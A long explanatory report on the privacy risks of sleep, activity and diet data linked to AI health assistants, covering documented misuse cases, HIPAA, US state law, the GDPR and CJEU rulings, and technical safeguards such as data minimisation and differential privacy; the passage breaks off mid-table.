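It is harder to show that an attacker has used such data to hurt someone. In July 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, while he was running in Krasnodar. Rzhitsky had posted his runs publicly on Strava, and media reports suggested that the killer had used them to plan the attack. No public evidence has confirmed this or ruled it out.

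### Insurers

Insurers lawfully use lifestyle records that customers volunteer. John Hancock, a US life insurer, announced in 2018 that it would add its Vitality programme to all its life policies. Customers can share activity data from a tracker to earn points towards rewards and lower premiums. Those who decline may pay more than those who share and exercise. People with disabilities or night jobs may find the points harder to earn.

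ProPublica found in 2018 that US insurers were using data from sleep apnoea machines to deny coverage to patients who did not use them enough. People with sleep apnoea, whose breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, often use a machine that blows air through a mask, and many of these machines report their use automatically. A common rule required patients to wear the mask for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights over a month. The data came from a prescribed medical device, not a fitness tracker, but each report was in effect a dated sleep record. Some patients had not known that their machine was sending it.

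People most fear that an insurer will secretly buy a lifestyle record, infer a condition from it and raise the premium. No well-documented case shows this happening with diet, sleep, activity or mood data, but insurers have obtained driving data in a similar way. General Motors collected data on drivers' braking and speed, which reached insurers through data brokers, and some drivers learned of it only when their premiums rose. The FTC took action against the company in 2025. A similar trade in lifestyle records is therefore plausible, although different laws apply to health and life insurance.

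### Employers

Workplace wellness schemes are lawful in many countries and often collect activity data. Some put considerable pressure on staff. In 2018, West Virginia planned to charge teachers an extra $25 a month for health insurance unless they earned points through an app called Go365. The plan became one of the grievances behind a statewide teachers' strike, and the state dropped it.

Employers have also paid for information about pregnancies. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the games company Activision Blizzard gave employees gift cards worth $1 a day for using Ovia, a pregnancy and fertility app. Ovia supplied the employer with combined, de-identified figures, such as how many users had high-risk pregnancies. Activision said it could not see individuals' data, and there was no evidence that it had identified anyone. But combined figures protect people only if the group is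 large enough, since a report of one high-risk pregnancy in a team with one pregnant member would reveal that her pregnancy is high-risk.

The experiments on matching activity records show that an employer could sometimes re-identify an employee's lifestyle record. No well-documented case shows an employer doing this, or denying someone a promotion because of a condition inferred from such a record. A case would be hard to uncover, because a rejected employee rarely learns the reason, and the employer could give a different one.

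### Intimate partners

Partners need the least technical skill to see someone's records, because they may know the passcode or already share an account. In 2019, the US sports reporter Jane Slater said she had discovered through their linked Fitbit accounts that a former boyfriend was cheating. His activity had risen sharply at four in the morning, when he was not at home. Nobody has tested her story, but it shows how little data a partner needs. A partner would know that no gym was open at that hour, and so would be less likely than a stranger to mistake the activity for exercise.

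Exercise data also came up in the trial over the murder of Moriah Wilson, a professional cyclist shot in Texas in 2022. In 2023 a jury convicted Kaitlin Armstrong, whose boyfriend had briefly dated Wilson. Prosecutors said Armstrong had used Strava to follow Wilson's movements, though the jury did not have to decide how much the app contributed. Armstrong was a jealous rival, not Wilson's partner, but the case is still stronger evidence of physical danger from lifestyle records than anything on record about insurers or employers.

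Abusers more often monitor a partner with tools made for spying. The FTC banned the company behind SpyFone from the surveillance business in 2021 because its software let people secretly follow someone's location, messages and phone use. Such software can also expose whatever a health assistant displays on the phone. There is no good estimate of how often abusers look at sleep, mood or period data, since these incidents seldom reach a court or newspaper.

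### AI health assistants in 2026

No publicly confirmed incident in 2026 involves the theft, sale or misuse of lifestyle records that users connected to the five health products launched early in the year. The closest case concerns ordinary chats. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September, claiming that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has ruled on the claim.

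In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. In 2025, search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some about mental health, that users had shared through public links. Those users had ticked a box to make the chats discoverable, but many probably did not expect strangers to find them. OpenAI has since removed the option.

The lack of confirmed incidents is weak evidence that the new products are safe, because they are so new. By 5 December 2026, the five had been available for a combined total of about 4.1 years. If serious incidents happened at random at a rate of r per product per year, the chance of seeing none would be

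e^(−4.1r)

This stays above 5% as long as r is below about 0.73, so a rate of one serious incident per product every 16 months would still be consistent with the record so far. That assumes every incident becomes public immediately. If only a quarter did, the true rate could be four times as high.

Large thefts are the most likely to become public, because criminals advertise stolen data and companies often have to report breaches. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large thefts than against small leaks. If an assistant mentions someone's insomnia in a message to their manager, neither person may realise that anything went wrong, and the company may have no duty to report it. A user who sees an advertisement for antidepressants can't tell whether it came from their sleep data, a web search or chance.

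The Flo case suggests how long improper data sharing can go undiscovered. The lawsuit covered a period starting in November 2016, and the Wall Street Journal's article appeared 27 months later. If a company had begun sharing connected records improperly when ChatGPT Health launched, and discovery took equally long, the public would learn of it in April 2028.

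## What health-data law requires

In the United States, the legal protection of a sleep record depends mainly on who holds it. Hospitals must follow detailed federal privacy rules. Tracker companies and chatbot providers mostly have to keep their own promises, report certain breaches and obey the laws of a few states. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places similar duties on all of them.

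### One night in three places

Suppose user 48213 lives in Washington State and has shared the ring's data with a hospital sleep clinic and ChatGPT. Three organisations then each hold a copy of Thursday's row, with its 08:35 bedtime and resting heart rate of 63. The table shows which of the main US rules apply to each copy.

| Holder | HIPAA | FTC's breach rule | Washington's health-data act |
|---|---|---|---|
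| Hospital | Yes | No | No, as long as HIPAA protects the data |
| Ring maker | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Probably | Probably |

OpenAI says in its November privacy notice that some of its users' health data "may constitute" consumer health data under Washington's act and a similar Nevada law. The FTC's rule covers records that can draw on several sources and that a company manages mainly for the user. ChatGPT's synced copy fits that description fairly well.

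The rules apply to each copy of a record separately. If a user gives a clinic a summary that ChatGPT wrote, HIPAA protects the copy in the clinic's files but not the one in the chat log.

### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, regulates health plans, healthcare clearinghouses and most healthcare providers, according to the US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012). The law also binds their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data on their behalf.

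Patients have a right to copies of their records and can ask a hospital to send them to an app. The app's maker is then working for the patient, not as the hospital's business associate, so HIPAA does not apply to its copy. HIPAA would apply if the hospital had hired the same company to run an assistant for its patients, even if the software were almost identical.

Sara Geoghegan, the privacy lawyer quoted earlier, said that connecting medical records to ChatGPT Health "would remove" their HIPAA protection, according to The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*. Strictly, only the copy in ChatGPT Health lacks that protection. The hospital must still protect the original, but that does little to help the patient if the copy leaks.

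HIPAA also has gaps inside hospitals. It does not cover employment records, even when the employer is a hospital. If a hospital employee gave the personnel office a month of sleep data to explain late arrivals, HIPAA would not protect that copy. Hospitals can also use patient data for treatment, billing and administration without the patient's permission, and can disclose it under a court order.

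### Removing 18 identifiers

A hospital can share records without patients' permission if it first de-identifies them. HIPAA then does not limit how anyone uses them, although HHS accepts that a small risk of identification remains.

Safe Harbor, the simpler of HIPAA's two routes to de-identification, requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier. They include names, email addresses, account numbers, device serial numbers, most locations smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient.

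For user 48213, the hospital would have to remove the account number, but it could substitute a random code and keep the key. HHS allows nothing more specific than the year of an event, so a cautious hospital would also drop the weekdays and perhaps the clock times. It could number the nights from 1 to 7 and replace each bedtime with hours slept. The step counts, heart rates, mood scores and most of the meals could stay, because they are not on the list of identifiers it must remove.

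Removing the dates gives little protection against an attacker who has another copy of the numbers. By the earlier estimate, three exact daily step counts carry about 40 bits of information. If the attacker knows that the three days were consecutive but not where they fall in a year's record, there are 363 possible starting days. That uncertainty reduces the information by log₂ 363, or about 8.5 bits, which leaves more than the roughly 28 bits needed to pick out one person in the United States.

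The last item on the list, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", probably doesn't cover such a series. HHS's example of an identifying characteristic is an occupation recorded as current president of the state university. Anyone can look up who holds that job, whereas a series of step counts identifies a person only to someone who has a second copy. The list also includes biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints. A raw heart recording might count as one, but a daily average heart rate almost certainly would not.

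HHS also interprets actual knowledge narrowly. A hospital does not know that its own data is identifiable merely because its staff have read studies of re-identification. Its privacy officer could read Na and colleagues' results on activity data and still release a similar file. But the hospital cannot rely on Safe Harbor if it learns that a particular recipient can identify patients in the data. For example, it could not use Safe Harbor to send exact step counts to the ring's maker if it knew that the maker held the same counts under users' email addresses.

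HHS defends this reading by saying that Safe Harbor was meant to be simple. A small clinic can follow a list without hiring a statistician. The list works reasonably well for a billing record with a few codes and dates, but a lifestyle record can have thousands of entries, none of which is an identifier by itself.

Safe Harbor also has a weakness with written notes. It requires the hospital to remove the names of the patient and of their relatives, employers and household members. In the earlier diary entry about Priya's leaving do, the hospital would have to remove the employer's name but could keep Priya's, because she is only a colleague. HHS warns that notes on a patient's lifestyle may make the patient easy to identify, but whether a hospital must remove more than the listed details depends on what it actually knows.

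### An expert's finding

In the second route, a qualified expert decides whether there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same file.

This route suits lifestyle records better because the expert has to consider who will receive them. A university that holds no named activity data poses less risk than an employer that runs a fitness scheme. The expert can also require changes, such as rounding step counts or removing the day of a race from the records.

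However, an expert's judgement can go out of date. HHS's 2012 guidance uses blood glucose results as an example of low-risk information because they vary. In the 2021 experiment mentioned earlier, researchers matched most glucose records to the right wearer. An expert who relied on that 2012 example could underestimate the risk from a continuous series of readings.

### The FTC's rule and its power over broken promises

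The FTC's 2009 Health Breach Notification Rule applies to personal health records held by companies outside HIPAA. In 2024 the agency amended the rule to make clear that it covers health apps and trackers. The amended definitions mention sleep, fitness, diet and mental health.

Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, a breach includes any disclosure that the user did not authorise, so a company can commit one without being hacked. The FTC used this interpretation against GoodRx and Premom. A company must notify affected users within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the company must notify the FTC at the same time, and if at least 500 of them live in one state, it must also notify the news media. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

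The rule does not limit what a company collects, how long it keeps the data or what it infers. It also works poorly for small leaks by an assistant. If an assistant mentions a user's insomnia in an email to a hotel, the user authorised the email but probably not that detail. Even if this counts as a breach, the 60-day period starts only when the company discovers it.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken privacy promises. So even if OpenAI is bound only by its own promises, as Geoghegan complains, the FTC can enforce them. However, it cannot easily stop a company from making weaker promises for the future.

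Applying new terms to old data is riskier for a company. In 2004, the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, over a privacy policy change that the company had applied to information it had already collected. OpenAI's November change on training could raise the same problem if it covers conversations from before 19 November, because the company was then promising not to train on them.

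A company's privacy promises can also be at risk when the company is sold. The Record cites the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, whose customers learned that their data was part of the sale. The FTC's chairman wrote in 2025 that any buyer should keep 23andMe's privacy promises.

Users cannot sue under the breach rule or the FTC's deception power, so enforcement depends on the agency's priorities and staff. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of ordinary deception.

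### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023 to protect health data that HIPAA leaves out. The act covers information that someone could reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It explicitly includes vital signs and bodily functions, so a heart rate reading clearly falls within it.

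A company needs consent to collect this data unless it needs the data to provide something the user asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data for other purposes, and the user's signed authorisation to sell it. Users can ask for a list of the outside companies that received their data, and can have their data deleted.

The act also covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning. The state's attorney general gives the example of a retailer that uses shopping data to score how likely customers are to be pregnant. The score is health data even if the purchases are not. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the act would probably protect the predictions for all 172 women the model flagged, including the 98 who were not pregnant, because the company would be using the scores to associate each of them with a pregnancy.

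The main question is when information identifies someone's health. A record of a week of meals without wheat may not do so if nobody draws a conclusion from it. If an assistant labels the user as probably having coeliac disease, that label almost certainly does. People who worry about what future models could infer would want the act to protect the meal record too, but a law that treated every shopping list as a medical file would be hard to comply with.

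Washington's health-data act has a stricter test for de-identified data than HIPAA's Safe Harbor. A company must not reasonably be able to link the data to a person or their device, must publicly promise not to try, and must bind recipients by contract. But the act exempts patient data that a hospital has de-identified under HIPAA. The same seven nights of sleep data could therefore count as de-identified when the hospital holds them but as protected health data when the ring maker does.

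Unlike the federal rules, Washington's act lets individuals sue. They must sue under the state's consumer-protection law, which requires an injury to their "business or property". Someone who felt humiliated when a partner learned of a pregnancy might have no claim unless they also lost money. The Californian law in the Flo case does not require proof of financial loss. A court applying Washington's act can triple the damages, but it can add no more than $25,000. Users brought the first lawsuit under the act in February 2025, against Amazon, over location data collected through code in other companies' apps.

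The act does not protect people acting as employees, which limits its use against an employer that misuses data from a wellness scheme. Nevada's law is similar but does not let individuals sue. New York's legislature passed a broad health-privacy bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it that December.

### Duties under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles information about an identifiable person in the EU, including a US company that offers its service there. A German hospital, the ring maker and OpenAI would all have to follow it if user 48213 lived in Berlin.

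Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data remains personal data for a company that can link it back to people. A smart-ring maker therefore still has duties under the law if it stores a user's records under an ID number and keeps the email addresses in another table. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the law has no equivalent of HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove. Data is anonymous only if no one is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology involved.

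European law treats health data as a special category that organisations may use only on certain grounds. For a consumer assistant, the obvious ground is explicit consent. Users must be able to refuse or withdraw it, and a setting that is on by default does not count as consent. A company in Europe would therefore struggle to justify training on health conversations by default, as OpenAI now does in the US.

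Purpose limitation means a company must state why it is collecting data and not use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. If it collects bedtimes to give advice about sleep, it cannot simply start using them to choose advertisements for sleeping pills. Data minimisation applies to each purpose separately, and companies must build it into their default settings by limiting how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

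Christakis sees a direct conflict between data minimisation and AI health assistants, which companies design to gather as much health data from as many sources as possible. He has a point, but minimisation still allows a company to collect the data a task requires. An assistant that plans meals for someone with coeliac disease needs data about the condition. The company has a much weaker case for collecting two years of heart rates for that task.

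In August 2022, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), applied minimisation in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The court accepted that publication could help prevent corruption. But it doubted that the website needed to name a spouse or partner, since it could refer to "spouse" and describe the relevant interest. Similarly, an assistant could tell a running coach that the user slept badly without sending exact bedtimes.

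### When an inference counts as health data

The second ruling in C-184/20 is even more important. According to *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, the court held that data which may indirectly reveal sensitive facts, including facts about a person's health, gets the same protection as data that states them. For example, the name of a person's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, even though the declaration never mentions it.

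Guessing someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name takes one simple step, but inferring depression from sleep and movement requires a model, and the answer is often wrong. If Google's SensorFM flagged people for a high depression score, about 45% of the flags would be correct at the halfway threshold, compared with 29% if people were picked at random. The 45% estimate uses the same bell-curve assumption as the pregnancy example.

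Two later rulings suggest that the court would not require much certainty. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies even if the sensitive information is incorrect or the company did not set out to obtain it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that orders for non-prescription medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

This protects people whom a model gets wrong, and the GDPR lets them ask to see such predictions and have them corrected. But almost anything could become health data. A wheat-free shopping list, a late bedtime and a slow walk can each indicate, with some probability, something about a person's health. If each needs explicit consent, users will see more requests and probably read fewer of them. The court has not set a minimum probability for data to count as health data, and none of the three cases involved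 a model's prediction from a lifestyle record.

### When a coded record is personal data

Suppose the ring maker sends user 48213's sleep records to a university without names and keeps the key that links the user number to a person. The university may have no realistic way to identify the user. The court considered this kind of situation in EDPS v SRB in September 2025.

The case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors for comments and passed some of the comments, labelled with codes, to the consultancy Deloitte. People complained that the board had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed.

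As CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains, the court made three findings:

- A person's opinions relate to that person by their nature, so a regulator need not examine their content or purpose to establish this.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. A recipient that cannot realistically identify the people may be outside the law for that data.
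- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original organisation could identify when it collected the data, not on what the recipient can identify.

The first finding probably covers a note such as "the night shifts are making me miserable". Under the second, the university's copy might not be personal data for the university. Under the third, the ring maker would still have to tell users that it shares their records. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses identical definitions, according to another law firm's analysis, Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

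Whether the university's copy counts as personal data can change. If an employer obtains it and has step counts under its employees' names, the copy is probably personal data in the employer's hands. Cheaper methods of identification could also make it personal data. In the Swiss experiment with simulated location trails, AI agents found correct names for about $5.35 each, which makes it harder to argue that identification would take unreasonable effort. That argument remains strong for heart rates alone, with no named copy to match them against.

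### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this recipient-based test to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a reform package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if someone else could.

Supporters of the change wanted to give organisations a reason to remove names and to make data easier to share for research. An organisation that can't tell whose record it holds can't easily answer that person's request to see it. Privacy regulators objected. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

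The change has made little progress. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed it from a draft in February 2026. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomed the removal, but Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that a later draft deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms.

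In April, the Council's presidency suggested a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for national delegations, describes a new article that would keep the definition but set out how to decide whether someone is identifiable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, would then issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents a recipient from identifying people. The opinion would not bind companies directly.

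EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. It keeps the current definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, which it must do before negotiations can begin. *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. The current rules are therefore likely to remain in force for some time.

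The governments also support an exception that would let companies process sensitive data while developing and running AI systems, with added safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). This part of the package may matter more to people who discuss their health with chatbots. The April draft limited the exception to "incidental and residual" data, meaning sensitive details that a company picks up unintentionally. That might cover a stray mention of insomnia in a chat about holidays, but it would be hard to apply to a product that invites users to connect their medical records.

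### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, is meant to make health records easier to share between countries and to use in research. Most of its main duties begin in 2029.

Under the regulation, a wellness app must meet common technical requirements and carry a label if its maker claims that it works with electronic health record systems. The regulation does not require every sleep tracker to connect to hospitals. When an app does connect, the user must agree before it sends anything to their medical record, and can choose which categories of data to share. For example, a user could share bedtimes with a sleep clinic but withhold the food log.

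Data from wellness apps can also be used for what the regulation calls secondary use, such as research, public-health statistics and training algorithms. A researcher must apply to a public body for a permit and explain the purpose. The body provides anonymous data unless the purpose requires pseudonymised data. Researchers work on the data inside a secure system and can take out only results that do not identify anyone. The regulation forbids them to re-identify people or to use the data for advertising, setting insurance premiums or making decisions that harm a person. Individuals can opt out of secondary use.

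Christakis points out that a university would need a permit to study the sleep of a million people, while a company whose users had connected their records could learn much the same from its own database, relying on their consent. The GDPR would still apply to the company, but no public body would check each project in advance. He wants European lawmakers to address this imbalance before the products arrive.

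### Whether strict rules keep useful products out

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where local rules require extra compliance work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*. People there could not use a tool that might have helped them understand a test result or prepare for an appointment, which is a real loss, especially for patients who wait months to see a specialist.

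Three European laws could apply to an AI health assistant. The GDPR restricts the use of health data, the Medical Device Regulation applies if the software has a medical purpose, and Christakis expects the EU's AI Act to classify these assistants as high-risk. The laws overlap, and a company may not know in advance how regulators will interpret them. A cautious company could therefore launch in the US first, even if it believed its product was lawful in Europe.

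The usual reply is that the law does not ban these products. Explicit consent is a lawful basis for using health data, and companies have sold sleep trackers in Europe for years, including Oura, which began in Finland. Connecting medical records also takes practical work that has little to do with privacy law, because each country has its own record systems and the US intermediaries may not connect to them. The lack of European launches therefore does not show how much of the delay is due to regulation.

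The delay also gave Europeans only limited protection, because they were already asking ordinary chatbots about their health. Offering them the new privacy protections separately, as Christakis wanted, would have brought those chats closer to complying with the GDPR. Strict rules also do not guarantee good conduct. Flo, which had users in Europe, kept sending data to outside companies for about nine months after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018.

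Christakis proposes letting companies test health assistants in Europe under a regulator's supervision, using the "sandboxes" that the AI Act already provides for. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before entering the market. Testing would give regulators evidence that a privacy notice cannot, such as which data an assistant actually retrieves and who can read it. It would also take time and expert staff, and a large company could probably afford it more easily than a small European rival.

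## Tests of data minimisation, access control and other safeguards

Under the GDPR, companies may use only the personal data a task requires, but each company has to work out how little data its assistant needs. Researchers have tested ways to send less data, make it less precise, restrict who can read it or keep it on the user's phone. Each safeguard reduces some harms but has little effect on others.

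| Safeguard | Mainly reduces | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Re-identification, sensitive inference and the size of any leak | Misuse of the data the task does need |
| Noise and synthetic data | Re-identification from published statistics and research files | The assistant's own copy |
| Access control | Snooping by staff, apps and other recipients | A provider that changes its own rules |
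| On-device processing | Leaks, court orders and reuse at the provider | Someone who can unlock the phone |
| Confidential computing | Access by the provider's staff | Oversharing in messages the assistant writes |

### Minute readings, daily totals or one average

Suppose a user asks whether they walked more this week than last. The phone could send the assistant step counts for every minute, daily totals or a single average calculated on the phone.

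| What the phone sends for each week | Questions the assistant can answer | What else the data reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 10,080 minute readings | When the user moves and how long they sit | Rough bedtimes, night shifts and the start time of Sunday's race |
| Seven daily totals | Which days were most active | Sunday's 31,400 steps, which suggest a race |
| One average (12,671 steps a day) | Whether this week was more active than last | The user's general level of activity |

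The average is enough for this question, and it gives an attacker who holds a copy of the daily counts with names attached much less to match. By the earlier estimate, an exact daily count carries about 13 bits of information, so seven counts carry about 93 bits. The average carries about 13 bits, which could still single out one of 5,000 employees. Rounding it to the nearest thousand leaves only about 3 bits.

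This safeguard also stops the assistant from noticing anything the user did not ask about. If the user asks why they feel flat, an average will not show the two night shifts that may explain it.

Sending somewhat coarser data may do little to prevent re-identification. When Na and colleagues matched adults on activity alone, they identified 5.6% from hourly totals, almost as many as from 20-minute blocks. The rate fell to 2.1% with four-hour blocks and 0.7% with eight-hour blocks.

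### Why dropping demographic details can protect more

In the same experiment, removing all six demographic details cut the match rate from 94.9% to 5.9%, while keeping them and switching to daily totals cut it only to 87.0%. Age and country of birth are identical in both files, whereas a person's steps on one day only roughly predict their steps on another. A few demographic details also produce many combinations. The paper describes its participants using only two categories each for sex, education and country of birth, three for income and four for ethnicity, which allows 96 combinations. Adding about 68 possible adult ages in whole years raises this to about 6,500, more than the number of adults in the test.

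*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* revisits a case in which the researcher Latanya Sweeney used postcode, date of birth and sex to find the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. A match on those three details had an estimated 77% chance of being correct under the paper's model. Knowing that he had five children would have raised this to 99.8%. The same four details would identify 79.4% of people in Massachusetts with high confidence.

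A company preparing a research file should therefore remove dates of birth and postcodes before it considers reducing the time detail of the records. Removing dates of birth makes the data less useful, because a resting heart rate means different things at 25 and 75, but a ten-year age band may be enough. Removing age also protects people best when the remaining data are coarse, because Apple's models could estimate age to within about three years from detailed data.

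### Minimisation in a trial of teenagers

A mental-health trial in four European countries built some of these safeguards into its app. According to *Study protocol of the e-Intervention Enhancing Mental Health in Adolescents (IMPROVA) project*, the app sends step counts and location only when a participant submits a questionnaire, and collects nothing in the background. It also rotates each location around the globe by a random amount that stays the same for that installation, so researchers can calculate how far a teenager travelled but not where.

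The trial loses detail about trends, because researchers can only compare one questionnaire with the next. The rotation also gives limited protection, because anyone who knew the true position of two points, such as the teenager's home and school, could work out the rotation and reverse it for all the others.

### Calculating the answer on the user's device

Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, tested a system that answers questions about data from continuous glucose monitors, which take a reading about every five minutes. The system sends a cloud language model calculated results instead of the readings. If a user asks how last weekend went, the model works out the dates and chooses a calculation, such as the share of time spent in the target range. Software on the user's device does the calculation and sends back the result, perhaps 72%, and the model puts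 it into words.

The researchers tested the system on 4,180 questions about the records of 19 people. On questions built from templates, the best models came within 1% of the right number in 94% of cases. On questions adapted from interviews with three people who use glucose monitors, the best score was 88%. Vague wording caused many of the errors. For example, a model might start "this afternoon" at one o'clock when the answer key started it at noon.

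Cui and colleagues' claim that personal health data never leaves the device is too strong, because the results sent to the cloud are health data too, and some include exact times. In one of the paper's examples, the model receives a result showing that a person's glucose rose by 30.6 mg/dL between 9:37 and 9:52 on a particular morning. The user's question also goes to the cloud, and a question such as "why do I crash after night shifts?" may reveal more than the answer. A model that could request unlimited results could rebuild the record hour by hour, so the software on the device needs to limit requests.

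### Removing details from prompts

People also type details that the assistant does not need. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how many of these details can be removed from a prompt before the answer gets worse. Their software finds personal details such as names, places, dates and jobs, and can delete each one, keep it, or replace it with something vaguer, such as "a city in the U.S." for New York. It starts with the most heavily censored version and restores details step by step until a judge model rates the answer as no worse than the original.

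On 315 everyday prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details in them and needed only 5.7% in full. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, could do without only 19.3%. Deleting details also hid them better than making them vaguer. Attacking models correctly guessed 3–8% of deleted details from the remaining text, compared with 6–15% of those made vaguer.

These figures show how much can be removed, but the method is not itself a safeguard, because it must send the full prompt to the model to get an answer for comparison. A real tool would have to choose what to remove before sending the prompt. When the researchers asked nine models to make that choice, the models usually kept more than GPT-5 had needed.

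Lifestyle records probably contain less that can be removed without making the assistant's answers worse. A question about a sore knee can usually be answered without the user's name or city, but an answer about tiredness may well depend on their bedtimes.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to a calculation, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible outputs,

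Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148.

Suppose an attacker knows every other record in a dataset and thinks a particular woman is equally likely to be pregnant or not. After seeing the published result, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that she is pregnant if ε is 0.1. The limit rises to 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 5. A real attacker would usually learn less.

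For example, if each person's daily count is capped at 30,000, one person can change the average daily steps of 10,000 users by at most 3 steps. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 3/ε. At ε = 0.1, this is 30 steps, which hardly anyone using the average would notice.

Differential privacy makes personal answers useless because it limits how much an answer can depend on any one person's data, and useful advice about someone's sleep has to depend on that person's sleep. If the dataset contains only user 48213, one record can change the answer by 30,000 steps, so the noise would average 300,000 steps.

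Tests on individual signals show a similar trade-off. In *C-AAE* (2025), researchers added noise to phone motion recordings from 24 people. Recognition of individuals fell to the level of guessing only at ε = 0.1, where software could identify activities such as walking only about 23% of the time. The researchers used this result to argue for their own alternative, so they had little reason to look for the best way to add noise.

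### Repeated releases

Each new statistic about the same people weakens the guarantee. Under basic composition, the simplest way to add up the loss, the factors multiply and the ε values add. A company that publishes a daily average at ε = 0.1 for a year has a total of

365 × 0.1 = 36.5

The corresponding factor, e^36.5, is about 7 quadrillion, so the formal guarantee is meaningless. A tighter calculation that allows for a one-in-a-million exception gives a total of about 14, which is still a very weak guarantee.

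To keep the year's total at 1, the company would have to add 36.5 times as much noise each day. In the example with 10,000 users, the noise would average about 1,100 steps. With a million users it would average only 11, so large companies can provide much stronger protection than small ones for the same loss of accuracy.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one day, the stated ε applies to each day separately, and someone with a year of data has much weaker protection overall. *Graph-Calibrated Differential Privacy for Correlated IoT Sensing Streams* reports tests on several kinds of sensor data, including activity data from wearables, but none of its guarantees covers all of one user's data.

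Most real uses of the method involve published statistics. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review, lists as examples US commuting patterns, broadband coverage by postcode, and the movement data that Facebook and Google released during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI health company could use the method to publish average sleep by region, for example.

### Adding up data that stays on phones

Noise protects the published result, but the company may still hold everyone's records. Federated analytics avoids this by leaving the records on users' phones and collecting only totals. In a common version called secure aggregation, phones add random numbers that cancel out when the counts are summed. One phone might add 4,211 to its count while another subtracts 4,211. Neither altered count reveals the original, but their sum is correct.

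*Adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions following COVID-19 vaccination* describes a study in which researchers could see only sums across participants. They therefore had to sort measures such as time spent at home into ranges and count how many people fell into each. They could not tell how many different people had contributed across several queries. Phones took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the study lost the data of anyone who deleted the app before their phone sent its totals. These limits are acceptable for research on a population, but the method cannot replace an assistant that answers questions about one person.

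### Synthetic records from rings and surveys

Synthetic data consists of invented records with statistical patterns similar to those of real ones. A company could share synthetic records with outside researchers instead of the real ones. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with data from a study of about 600 first-year university students who wore Oura rings and answered weekly surveys.

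The software counts how often pairs of answers occur together, such as short sleep and high stress, adds noise to the counts, and generates new rows that match the noisy counts. The table compares the results of two analyses on the real data and on synthetic versions. The first estimates how a student's stress score changes with an extra hour of sleep. The second scores how well a model predicts stress from the survey, with 1 being a perfect score.

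| Data | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep | Prediction of stress (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | −0.90 | 0.71 |
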